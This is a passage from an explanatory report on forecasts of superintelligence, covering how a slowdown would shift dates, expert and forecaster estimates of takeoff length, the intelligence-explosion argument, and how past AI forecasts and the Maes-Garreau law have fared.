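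Mowshowitz thinks the new dates have moved in the right direction, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028. He thinks anyone who changed their mind dramatically in November had ignored what the companies had been saying for months. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If Mowshowitz is right, part of the sudden shift in the forecasts comes from people catching up with old evidence, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate that shift into 2027.

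### Halving the rate of progress

Erdil's forecast of 2040 illustrates that a trend can slow. The three-number model from August shows how much it would have to slow to give a date in the 2040s. Kokotajlo's inputs require 4.25 doublings from mid-August 2026, and the table varies only the doubling time.

| Rate of progress | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 2.5 months | July 2027 |
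| Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | May 2028 |
| Half as fast | 10 months | Early 2030 |
| A quarter as fast | 20 months | Late 2033 |
| About an eighth as fast | 38 months | January 2040 |

Halving the rate of progress doubles the time that remains, so it delays later dates by more years. It moves Kokotajlo's date by less than two years. Counting from December 2026, it would move a median of mid-2034 to about 2042, and a median of 2040 to the 2050s. A moderate slowdown is therefore enough to move a date in the early 2030s into the 2040s, but progress would have to almost stop to do the same for someone who expects full coding automation in 2028.

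The calculation applies the change in rate immediately and permanently. A slowdown that began in 2028 would not delay a milestone reached before then. The Automated Coder is also an early milestone, and the same slowdown would delay later ones more.

### What could bend the trend

Growth in computing power could slow because companies have been spending more on training every year and cannot increase their budgets at the same rate forever. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events. They expected growth in training compute and the human workforce to slow, and progress to slow with it, not counting any help from AI. In the invented example at the start of this section, a complete stop in hardware growth doubled the wait. A partial slowdown would add less delay, and a large enough gain in research methods could offset it.

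Better methods may not make up for it, however, because researchers find them by running experiments. METR's report made Tom Davidson, of the research organization Forethought, expect AI to automate AI research considerably sooner, but it changed his mind less about what follows. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he writes that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra research labor is nearly useless on its own. The doubling doesn't test the more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

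Some methods may also work only in very large systems, so nobody could discover them on small ones. Even a million artificial researchers would then have to wait for the next big training run. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic removed the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. In August, the AI Futures Project had already added to its model the time a company needs to train a new system before it can benefit from a discovery, which made very fast progress less likely in the model.

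If computing bottlenecks capped AI progress at several times today's pace, the cap alone would not delay superintelligence until the 2040s. At three times today's pace, four years would bring as much progress as twelve years at the current rate. Bottlenecks put the date into the 2040s only if they appear early, while AI is still some way from automating research, or if the milestone is much further off than Kokotajlo thinks.

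Tasks that resist automation could have a larger effect. If AI did 90% of a research team's work instantly but could not help with the other 10%, the team would work at most ten times as fast, unless it found a way to need less of the remaining work. A milestone that covers every occupation is even stricter, which may be why the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's dates for AGI are so late. Learning on the job, which Patel says AI does poorly, may be one such task, and so may physical work, for the milestones that include it.

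People could also choose to go slower. Christiano wants the leading companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which the AI Futures Project lays out in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. The same people can therefore forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and campaign for superintelligence to come much later. The scenario describes what they would like governments to do, and the year in its title is not their median forecast.

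The forecasts for 2027 deliberately leave out the possibility of a slowdown, so an overall probability has to account for it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 25% chance of a slowdown firm enough to rule it out that year. The overall chance is 60% of the remaining 75%, or 45%, which makes the milestone less likely than not even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

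A six-month pause would delay a milestone by about six months, or less if companies keep buying chips during the pause and catch up afterwards. Delaying a milestone from 2027 to 2040 would take a complete halt of thirteen years, or a longer partial slowdown, and every country able to reach that milestone would have to take part. Christiano and the AI Futures Project both fear that China could steal an American company's work. If that happened, a pause by that company alone might affect who builds superintelligence more than when it is built.

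## How long from human-level AI to superintelligence

If high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives in 2047, the forecast 50% date, superintelligence could follow in 2048 or in the 2070s, depending on the length of the interval between them, which forecasters call the takeoff. Someone born in 1980 would be 68 in 2048 and 95 in 2075. In surveys, AI researchers have mostly expected the takeoff to last decades, while forecasters on Metaculus and at the AI Futures Project think a few years is more likely.

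### Where "superintelligence by 2060" came from

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of then, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. The means were 19% and 62%, because a minority expected a very fast takeoff and another minority doubted thirty years would be enough.

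Tim Urban turned these answers into a calendar date, which the two philosophers had not done, on his popular blog Wait But Why (2015). He noted that nobody had asked respondents for the interval with a 50% chance, guessed that they would have said twenty years, and added this to the 2040 median for HLMI to get 2060. He placed that date "right in the center of the world of AI experts", but called the statistics speculative. The series reached many people new to the subject. Guan's *Wait But Why* (2015), on the Future of Life Institute's website, recommended it as a primer for laypeople.

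Urban's guess of twenty years was good, since a straight line from a 10% probability after two years to 75% after thirty reaches 50% after about nineteen years. His claim about the center of expert opinion is weaker, because the four groups in the survey differed on both the HLMI date and the interval. The last column below shows the result of his method for each group, using a straight line instead of his guess.

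| Group | 50% date for HLMI | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years | HLMI date plus median interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 2055 |
| Philosophy conference | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 2072 |
| Greek association | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 2077 |
| Most-cited authors | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 2080 |
| Everyone | 2040 | 10% | 75% | 2059 |

Only the estimates from the AGI conference participants, the largest group, put superintelligence before 2060. Estimates from the most-cited authors, who have the best claim to be leading experts, put it twenty years after Urban's date.

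When AI Impacts asked a similar question in 2023, the 282 respondents gave medians of 10% and 60%, which implies a 50% chance after about 24 years. This survey defined both human-level AI and superintelligence more strictly than the older one did, and it is hard to say whether that should lengthen or shorten the interval between them.

### Shorter intervals from forecasters

In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, Metaculus user casens (2021) asked forecasters how long it would take to get from weak AGI to superintelligence. The median forecast was 42 months in November 2024, when the question had 283 forecasters, and had fallen to 33 months by late October 2025.

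The forecast behind these medians is very lopsided. When 320 people had answered, the Metaculus median was 30 months, but the forecasters gave about a 12% chance that the takeoff would last more than fifty years. In that case, a person who was a young adult at the start would be old or dead by the end.

In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also expected a short takeoff. He measured it from the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's programmers, to an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. The group's model gave a 26% chance that this would take less than a year and a 43% chance that it would take less than three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will also speed up chip design and production. Daniel Kokotajlo trusted the model's takeoff forecast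 less than its date for the Automated Coder, because so few people have studied what happens after AI takes over AI research.

| Forecast | Start of the interval | Chance of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AI does most professions as well as a typical human | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI does every task better and more cheaply than workers | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
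| casens on Metaculus, October 2025 | "Weakly general" AI | 50% within 33 months |
| Lifland, December 2025 | AI replaces a company's programmers | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |

Different starting points cannot explain why the forecasts in the last two rows are so much faster. Lifland starts from an AI that can only replace programmers, which is further from superintelligence than the AI Impacts survey's starting point, an AI that already does every task better than people. Yet he thought three years would probably be enough, while the typical researcher in the survey gave only a 10% chance that two years would be.

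The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, placed the whole step from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in February 2026 that if events kept moving at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to lengthen the takeoff, before counting any help from AI.

### The feedback argument

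The case for a short takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in the 1960s that machines able to improve their own abilities could set off an "intelligence explosion". Each generation of AI would design a successor that was better at designing AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the idea for many years, defines an intelligence explosion as a process in which using intelligence to improve intelligence makes the next round of effort yield a larger improvement.

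Whether AI progress would speed up depends on two opposing effects. Better AI does research faster, but researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Suppose that AI does all AI research, that the first doubling of its ability takes a year, and that each doubling doubles the speed of research. The table shows what happens if each doubling takes 1.5, 2 or 2.5 times as much work as the one before.

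| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9 months | 4 weeks | 3.8 years |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 2.5 times | 15 months | 7.5 years | 33 years |

Progress accelerates if the work needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the speed of research, and slows down if the work grows faster, even though the researchers keep getting better. A modest change in how fast the work grows moves the total from under four years to more than thirty, which is roughly the range over which the surveyed researchers and the forecasters disagree. Nobody has measured this growth rate for AI that does its own research, and it could change along the way. The number of doublings between human-level AI and superintelligence is also unknown.

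The main practical obstacle is computing power for experiments, since having more good ideas does not automatically give a laboratory more chips to test them. Suppose that doubling AI's ability makes research only 1.4 times as fast, because experiments have to wait for chips. In the most favorable row of the table, the ten doublings would then take about 14 years instead of 3.8, and each would take slightly longer than the last.

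The AI Futures Project's model includes both effects, and research taste is the deciding factor. Once AI has automated coding, further improvements in coding help less and less, because the programs are ready before the computers are free to run them. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. In the model's fastest simulations, taste improves quickly enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and AI goes from matching the best researcher to superintelligence within months, without more chips. In other simulations, the acceleration dies out, and AI doesn't reach superintelligence until the company has built more computers.

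### What researchers think of the argument

In 2023, AI Impacts asked 299 researchers how likely a version of the feedback argument was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Of the respondents, 29% thought it likely or quite likely, 24% (including the median respondent) gave it about an even chance, and 47% called it unlikely or quite unlikely.

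Another 298 researchers estimated the chance that HLMI would dramatically speed up technological progress, for example by a factor of ten. Their median estimates were 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty, so most of them expected something like the result of the feedback argument, given enough time. Both medians were higher than those their colleagues gave for superintelligence over the same periods. Millions of machines of roughly human ability could make progress ten times as fast by doing research, without any single machine being vastly better than a human.

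*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives a clearer picture of the reasons behind such answers, based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. Doubts about an intelligence explosion were much more common, and 16 interviews included technical reasons for skepticism. Limited computing power came up in 11 interviews and limited data in five.

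Fifteen of the researchers separated having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while AI models tend to learn what is typical. If so, an AI company could have unlimited proposals and still need scarce experiments to find the few worth pursuing. This objection has weakened since the interviews. By August 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 had matched human experts in research taste in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, though only on tasks whose answers researchers could verify.

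Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers attributed the difference to working closer to the technology, where they had watched one supposed limit after another disappear. Skeptics replied that the companies have investors to impress, and some company researchers acknowledged that firm believers are the most likely to leave a university for a leading laboratory. Both explanations are plausible, and the interviews can't distinguish between them.

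They also can't show how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some of them by searching for papers on intelligence explosions and self-improving AI. People who think the subject is silly are less likely to write such papers or to spend an hour discussing it.

In the same study, half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view expected companies to keep AI capable of doing AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected them to release it. Selling access would help competitors and use up chips that the company needs for research. The AGI test used by the Forecasting Research Institute requires a system that people can buy. If companies keep their best systems private, the first system to meet that test could go on sale late in the takeoff, or even after superintelligence, and the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence would look much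 shorter to the public than it was.

### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

Faster progress shortens the takeoff proportionally. With the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a threefold acceleration, in which some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The specialists' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

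The forecasters then gave estimates on the assumption that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects by 2027. The superforecasters' median probability that the pace would triple rose to 18%, while the specialists' rose only slightly, to 20.5%. Both groups still thought tripling unlikely, but this is weaker evidence against the feedback argument than it seems, because AI that reached that level during 2027 would have less than two years before the deadline to raise the average pace over a full two-year period. The specialists also thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, so they seem to have regarded month-long projects as only part of the job.

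The pilot had so few participants that changing one or two answers could shift either median considerably, and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The forecasts are also more than a year old. METR has since estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, and would not be surprised if it had tripled. The 8% forecast now looks low, although METR's estimate doesn't settle the pilot's question, which concerns two full years and a different measure of progress.

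### Why the medians cannot be added

Urban added a median interval to a median date, which usually gives too early a median date for superintelligence. For example, suppose that human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2038, 2047, 2062 or 2090, and that the takeoff from there to superintelligence is equally likely to last 1, 2, 5, 20 or 60 years. The median date is 2047 and the median interval is 5 years, which add up to 2052. But if the length of the takeoff doesn't depend on when it starts, all 25 combinations are equally likely, and the median date for superintelligence is 2064.

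| Human-level AI | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 20 years | 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2035 | 2050 | 2090 |
| 2038 | 2039 | 2040 | 2043 | 2058 | 2098 |
| 2047 | 2048 | 2049 | 2052 | 2067 | 2107 |
| 2062 | 2063 | 2064 | 2067 | 2082 | 2122 |
| 2090 | 2091 | 2092 | 2095 | 2110 | 2150 |

Ten of the 25 dates fall in or before 2052, so the chance of superintelligence by then is 40%. The median date is 2064. Adding the medians of the two forecasts gives 2052, which is twelve years too early, because both forecasts are skewed toward long delays. The shortest takeoff is only four years shorter than the median, while the longest is 55 years longer. A long delay in either step is enough to push superintelligence past 2052.

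Real forecasts have tails at least this long, even from people known for expecting superintelligence soon. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were 2028 and 2165.

The same calculation can be applied to the 2023 survey by drawing straight lines between the published points. The researchers' combined forecast put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at just over 50%. Combining that forecast with their own answers about the interval gives only about a 17% chance of superintelligence by 2050. Combining the same forecast with the Metaculus interval more than doubles that chance, to nearly 40%, although Metaculus measures from a weaker kind of AI.

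These figures assume that the two steps are independent, but they probably aren't. If AI turns out to be good at AI research, human-level AI is likely to come early and the takeoff is likely to be short. Pairing the earliest date in the table with the shortest interval, the next date with the next interval, and so on leaves five possibilities: 2031, 2040, 2052, 2082 and 2150. Their median is 2052, so adding the medians gives the correct median date in this extreme case. The same pairing in the 2023 survey raises the chance of superintelligence by 2050 from 17% to about 30%.

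A later arrival of human-level AI could also mean a shorter takeoff. If human-level AI arrives late because researchers lacked some crucial idea, the world will have spent the extra years building chips, and the new AI could use all of them at once. In the table, pairing the latest date with the shortest interval and the earliest date with the longest puts the median back at 2064.

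## How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can check forecasts of superintelligence yet, but many of the groups whose dates appear in earlier sections have made other forecasts that can now be checked. Most of these groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did between 2022 and 2026, and they were furthest off in mathematics. Forecasts of human-level AI go back to 1950, and all the dates that have passed were too early. More recently, AI company leaders have also given dates that were too early, though usually by months rather than decades.

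### The 2054 forecast for mathematics

In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date researchers gave for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026. If so, the researchers expected a wait roughly 17 times as long as the actual one.

Practiced forecasters expected a solution sooner, but still later than it came. In 2025 the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave a 60% chance of one by 2040, and Murphy and colleagues counted substantial help to human mathematicians as success. On Metaculus, the 17 people who had answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (Metaculus, 2024) gave a median of December 2035, with about a one-in-four chance before 2030. Their question is stricter, because the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal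 must publish the result. Todd, who is also on the LEAP panel, put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. He thought coming up with new ideas might be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Events with a 7% chance happen about once in fourteen tries, so one surprise doesn't prove that Todd reasoned badly. But hundreds of other open problems were solved by October, so the forecasters can't attribute the surprise to a single lucky result.

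*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used the Riemann hypothesis as its example of something nobody could sensibly date. It distinguished insight from "grind", which is progress through hard work and money. People predict grind fairly well, but a proof that needs a new idea could come next year or next century. AI's mathematical results in 2026 suggest that grind can produce insight, since companies had improved their models largely through years of spending and engineering. Forecasters who knew how fast the models were improving still didn't foresee what the models would be able to prove.

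### Tests and revenue

Forecasters were already misjudging AI progress before ChatGPT's release. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, scores 38 of the 172 questions from the institute's 2022 tournament. Four of the 38 were about AI's results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and on the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, subject experts had given the actual outcomes of these four a 24.6% chance, and superforecasters 9.7%. An AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had thought 8.6% likely and superforecasters 2.3%.

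These forecasters also overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the real price was $7.50, and they expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. A general habit of expecting little to change can't explain both the underestimates and the overestimates. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts on the experts' own subjects, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The choice of questions favored the rule somewhat, because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

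People who expected fast progress forecast the results of AI tests much more accurately. Epoch AI analyzed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, whom the website AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040.

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
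| Machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

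Two of the five test forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The revenue forecast was the furthest below the actual result, partly because its starting figure was out of date. The companies' revenue was actually about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024, but even tripling that, as the more optimistic forecasters would have done, gives only $19.2 billion. The same people expected AI to worry the public much more than it did.

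### Who was closest

The LEAP panel began forecasting in the summer of 2025, with more recent evidence than the AI Digest group had, but it still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd compared several of the panel's forecasts, including his own, with what had happened by October 2026.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
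| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026 | Over 3 hours by early May 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

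Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most people's. On the programming test, his 23% was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. AI came within seven points of that score before the end of 2025.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but also underestimated it. He thinks only the company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. He estimates that events they predicted within six months took six to eighteen months.

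He is judging a debate he took part in, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he reports his own mistakes, and most of the numbers are easy to check. His ranking of the groups is less certain than his finding that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress. The ranking is based on a few questions, mostly about tests and revenue, and several of them measure much the same thing. A new model that is better at mathematics is usually better at programming too, so one unexpectedly good model can make several forecasts wrong at once.

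Most of the panel, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and he finds that it hasn't had one. Dwarkesh Patel has argued that AI becomes more impressive as quickly as people with early dates predict, but more useful only as quickly as people with late dates predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 results largely support this, except that revenue grew faster than either group expected. Companies were evidently paying for AI well before it visibly affected national statistics.

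### Dates that came too early

Alan Turing estimated in 1950 that by 2000 a machine would pass the Turing test 30% of the time. By 1970, at least one writer was predicting that human-level AI would arrive soon. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and could extract a date for AI with roughly human abilities from 95 of them. By 2012, fifteen of those dates had passed without such AI, and most of those fifteen predictions predated the slump in AI research in the 1980s and 1990s.

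Optimists have a worse record than skeptics, partly because only optimists gave dates early enough to have passed. A 1970 prediction of AI for 2070, for example, could not yet be called wrong. *AI timeline predictions* (Armstrong, 2012) found that nobody in the database before the 1990s gave a date more than fifty years ahead. Skeptics of that period tended to declare AI impossible, so they gave no date that could turn out wrong. The failures are good evidence that confident early predictions deserve suspicion, but they don't show that the skeptics understood the technology better.

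People close to the work have also made more recent forecasts that missed. In late 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had marked this forecast and three others as missed. In the other three, Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected AI to write 90% of code that year, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had expected radiologists to be obsolete by 2021. The only hit among the site's five settled forecasts was the Olympiad gold medal in 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely.

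The anonymous site's count of one hit in five is compatible with Todd's much more favorable verdict on company leaders, because Todd looked at how late the predictions were. The site picks the most prominent predictions and grades each as a hit or a miss, so one that comes true six months late counts the same as one that comes true ten years late. Amodei's best-known forecast, that AI will be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, still has a year left.

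### How fast events followed AI 2027

*AI 2027* made enough dated predictions that its timeline could be checked against actual progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, calculated that the quantities it predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. This figure averages over categories of prediction, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75% or 84%. They raised their preferred estimate to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%.

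At 75% of the scenario's pace, an event it placed a year after its start would take sixteen months, and at 65% it would take eighteen and a half. These are small delays for a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast. But some of the apparent catching up may come from a change in the list of predictions, because by August the group had dropped its old ones for mid-2025 tests. In one of those tests, AI fixed 74.5% of a set of software faults, well short of the predicted 85%.

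Revenue was higher than in the scenario, where the largest AI company earns at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then. The political forecasts were less accurate. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into a single national effort by August, which had not happened. The largest error was in the forecast of a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI, and the AI Digest forecasters had made the same mistake.

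For most of this period, Lifland and colleagues also judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than they had predicted. In November, they calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario if METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic is right. Their assessment had changed from behind schedule to ahead within nine months, partly because nobody outside the companies can measure the speed-up well.

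### The Maes–Garreau law

A popular explanation for failed predictions is that people expect the technology to arrive just in time to save them from death. In the early 1990s, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to copy their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions of when this would become possible and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recalled in a book that the dates matched for every predictor. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

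Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, turned the idea into a law and named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope. In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (The Technium, 2007), he defined the point as the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. His law is that "most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point". Kelly's chart of Singularity predictions gave the law modest support. In half the cases, the predictor would see the event if they lived to 100.

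Kelly's law, read literally, is much weaker than what Maes reported, because it only requires the predicted date to fall within the predictor's lifetime. A forty-year-old who honestly expects AI in twenty years satisfies it. To test for wishful thinking, researchers have to check whether predicted dates cluster near the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala looked at 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, and compared each predicted date with the predictor's expected year of death. Twelve of the dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over fifty years, about a fifth would have fallen in that ten-year window by chance. An earlier version of the analysis found six out of 37, or 16%.

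The predictors' ages also give little sign that people expect AI to arrive at the end of their own lives. If they did, and assumed they would live to about eighty, a thirty-year-old would predict a wait of fifty years and a seventy-year-old a wait of ten. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of -0.017 between age and predicted wait in a later version of the database, which is practically zero.

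AI Impacts suggests that the Maes-Garreau law may hold for technologies that would save lives directly, such as copying a mind, but not for human-level AI. This leaves it unclear whether the law applies to superintelligence, which many people expect to cure diseases or extend life. The test can't answer that question because the database contains only a few dates for superintelligence, and Armstrong treated them as dates for human-level AI.

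In 2007 the average predicted date for the Singularity was 2040, and Kelly also pointed out that most baby boomers would be dead by about then. If dates in the 2040s came from the boomers' hopes, younger forecasters should have given later ones. The AI Digest group were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, when most people who have recently started work will have decades left to live. They volunteered for a survey on AI progress, so they are not typical of their generation, but their dates are far too early for the law to explain.

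Lifespans can shape forecasts even without wishful thinking. Kelly suggested that people find it hard to imagine the world after their death, so they place events before it. Brooks openly took his age into account in the predictions he published in 2018. He stopped at 2050 because he would be 95 and probably too tired to argue about the results, and he marked some events "Not In My Lifetime".

### Always twenty years away?

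Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of the 95 dated predictions, more than a third, placed AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. The fifteen failed predictions were distributed similarly. A date about twenty years away is convenient because it is close enough to make the subject important, but far enough away that the predictor may have retired before anyone can check. Armstrong thought modern experts were unlikely to be well informed and unbiased if their predictions looked so much like those already known to be wrong.

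The paper also reported that experts and non-experts gave almost identical answers, but that result came from a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala instead used a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a date, apparently misreading its label "expert authority" as "expert". Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong then compared the actual experts with the non-experts and found clear differences.

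| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The cluster therefore remains after the correction, mainly among people who had chosen to work on AGI or write about the future. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that people are more likely to publish a date if they think AI is close enough to be worth discussing, so a collection of published predictions will contain too many near dates even if nobody is biased.

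The pattern of always placing human-level AI about twenty years away is weaker in surveys, which also include people who would never have published a date. In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the wait fell from 45 years to 38. In 2023 it fell to 24. The median wait on Metaculus has fallen from about fifty years to four since 2020. Forecasts that fit the pattern may still be right. A 2010 forecast that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away pointed to a year between 2026 and 2035, which is when many specialists now expect it.

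### From two years to twenty

The recent errors bear on a date in the 2040s only if their cause will persist for the next twenty years. Suppose a forecaster's median date for AGI is 2050, like that of the typical LEAP expert, and AI has just done in one year what the forecaster expected to take two. If AI has jumped a year ahead but will now continue at the expected rate, the date moves to 2049. If everything takes half as long as the forecaster thought, the remaining 24 years become 12, and the date moves to 2038.

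Todd's account of his mistakes supports something in between. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether it would continue at the new rate or fall back. Many of his forecasts were about halfway between those two outcomes, but the faster rate continued. He had also misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. His mistake about the rate of progress affects a forecast date for AGI, but only for as long as the faster rate lasts, while his mistake about test scores needn't affect that date at all.

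Forecasters can also learn from their errors, in which case their latest dates already include the correction. Todd thinks his forecasts improved after the end of 2025. The LEAP panel had seen most of the same evidence when it gave its AGI date in the spring of 2026, so adjusting that date for the panel's 2025 mistakes could count them twice. The panel probably hadn't corrected enough, though. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a new model had almost reached the panel's end-of-year forecast for software tasks before the survey closed.

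Even good forecasters can be surprised. Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 she predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. A few months later she decided that the prediction had already proved wrong, but in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) she found the case less clear than she had assumed.

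People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI. Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland have differed mainly over how well the tests measure the ability to do real work. Test problems are clearly defined and give quick feedback, while an AI company's research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. If Erdil is right, scores could keep exceeding forecasts for years without making his AGI date much earlier.

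Neither side has been clearly more accurate so far. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 made bolder forecasts than the others but were no more accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views of the long-term risks to humanity. On present evidence, then, choosing the best short-term forecasters and adopting their date for AGI would be a weak method.

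Armstrong and Sotala argue that experts tend to judge well when a task repeats and they soon learn whether they were right. Yearly forecasts of AI test scores now meet both conditions, so people may get better at them. But AGI can arrive only once, and someone who forecasts it for 2050 gets no direct feedback for decades.

Partial feedback will come in 2030, when the next group of tournament questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

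## Who will be alive in 2040, 2050 and 2060

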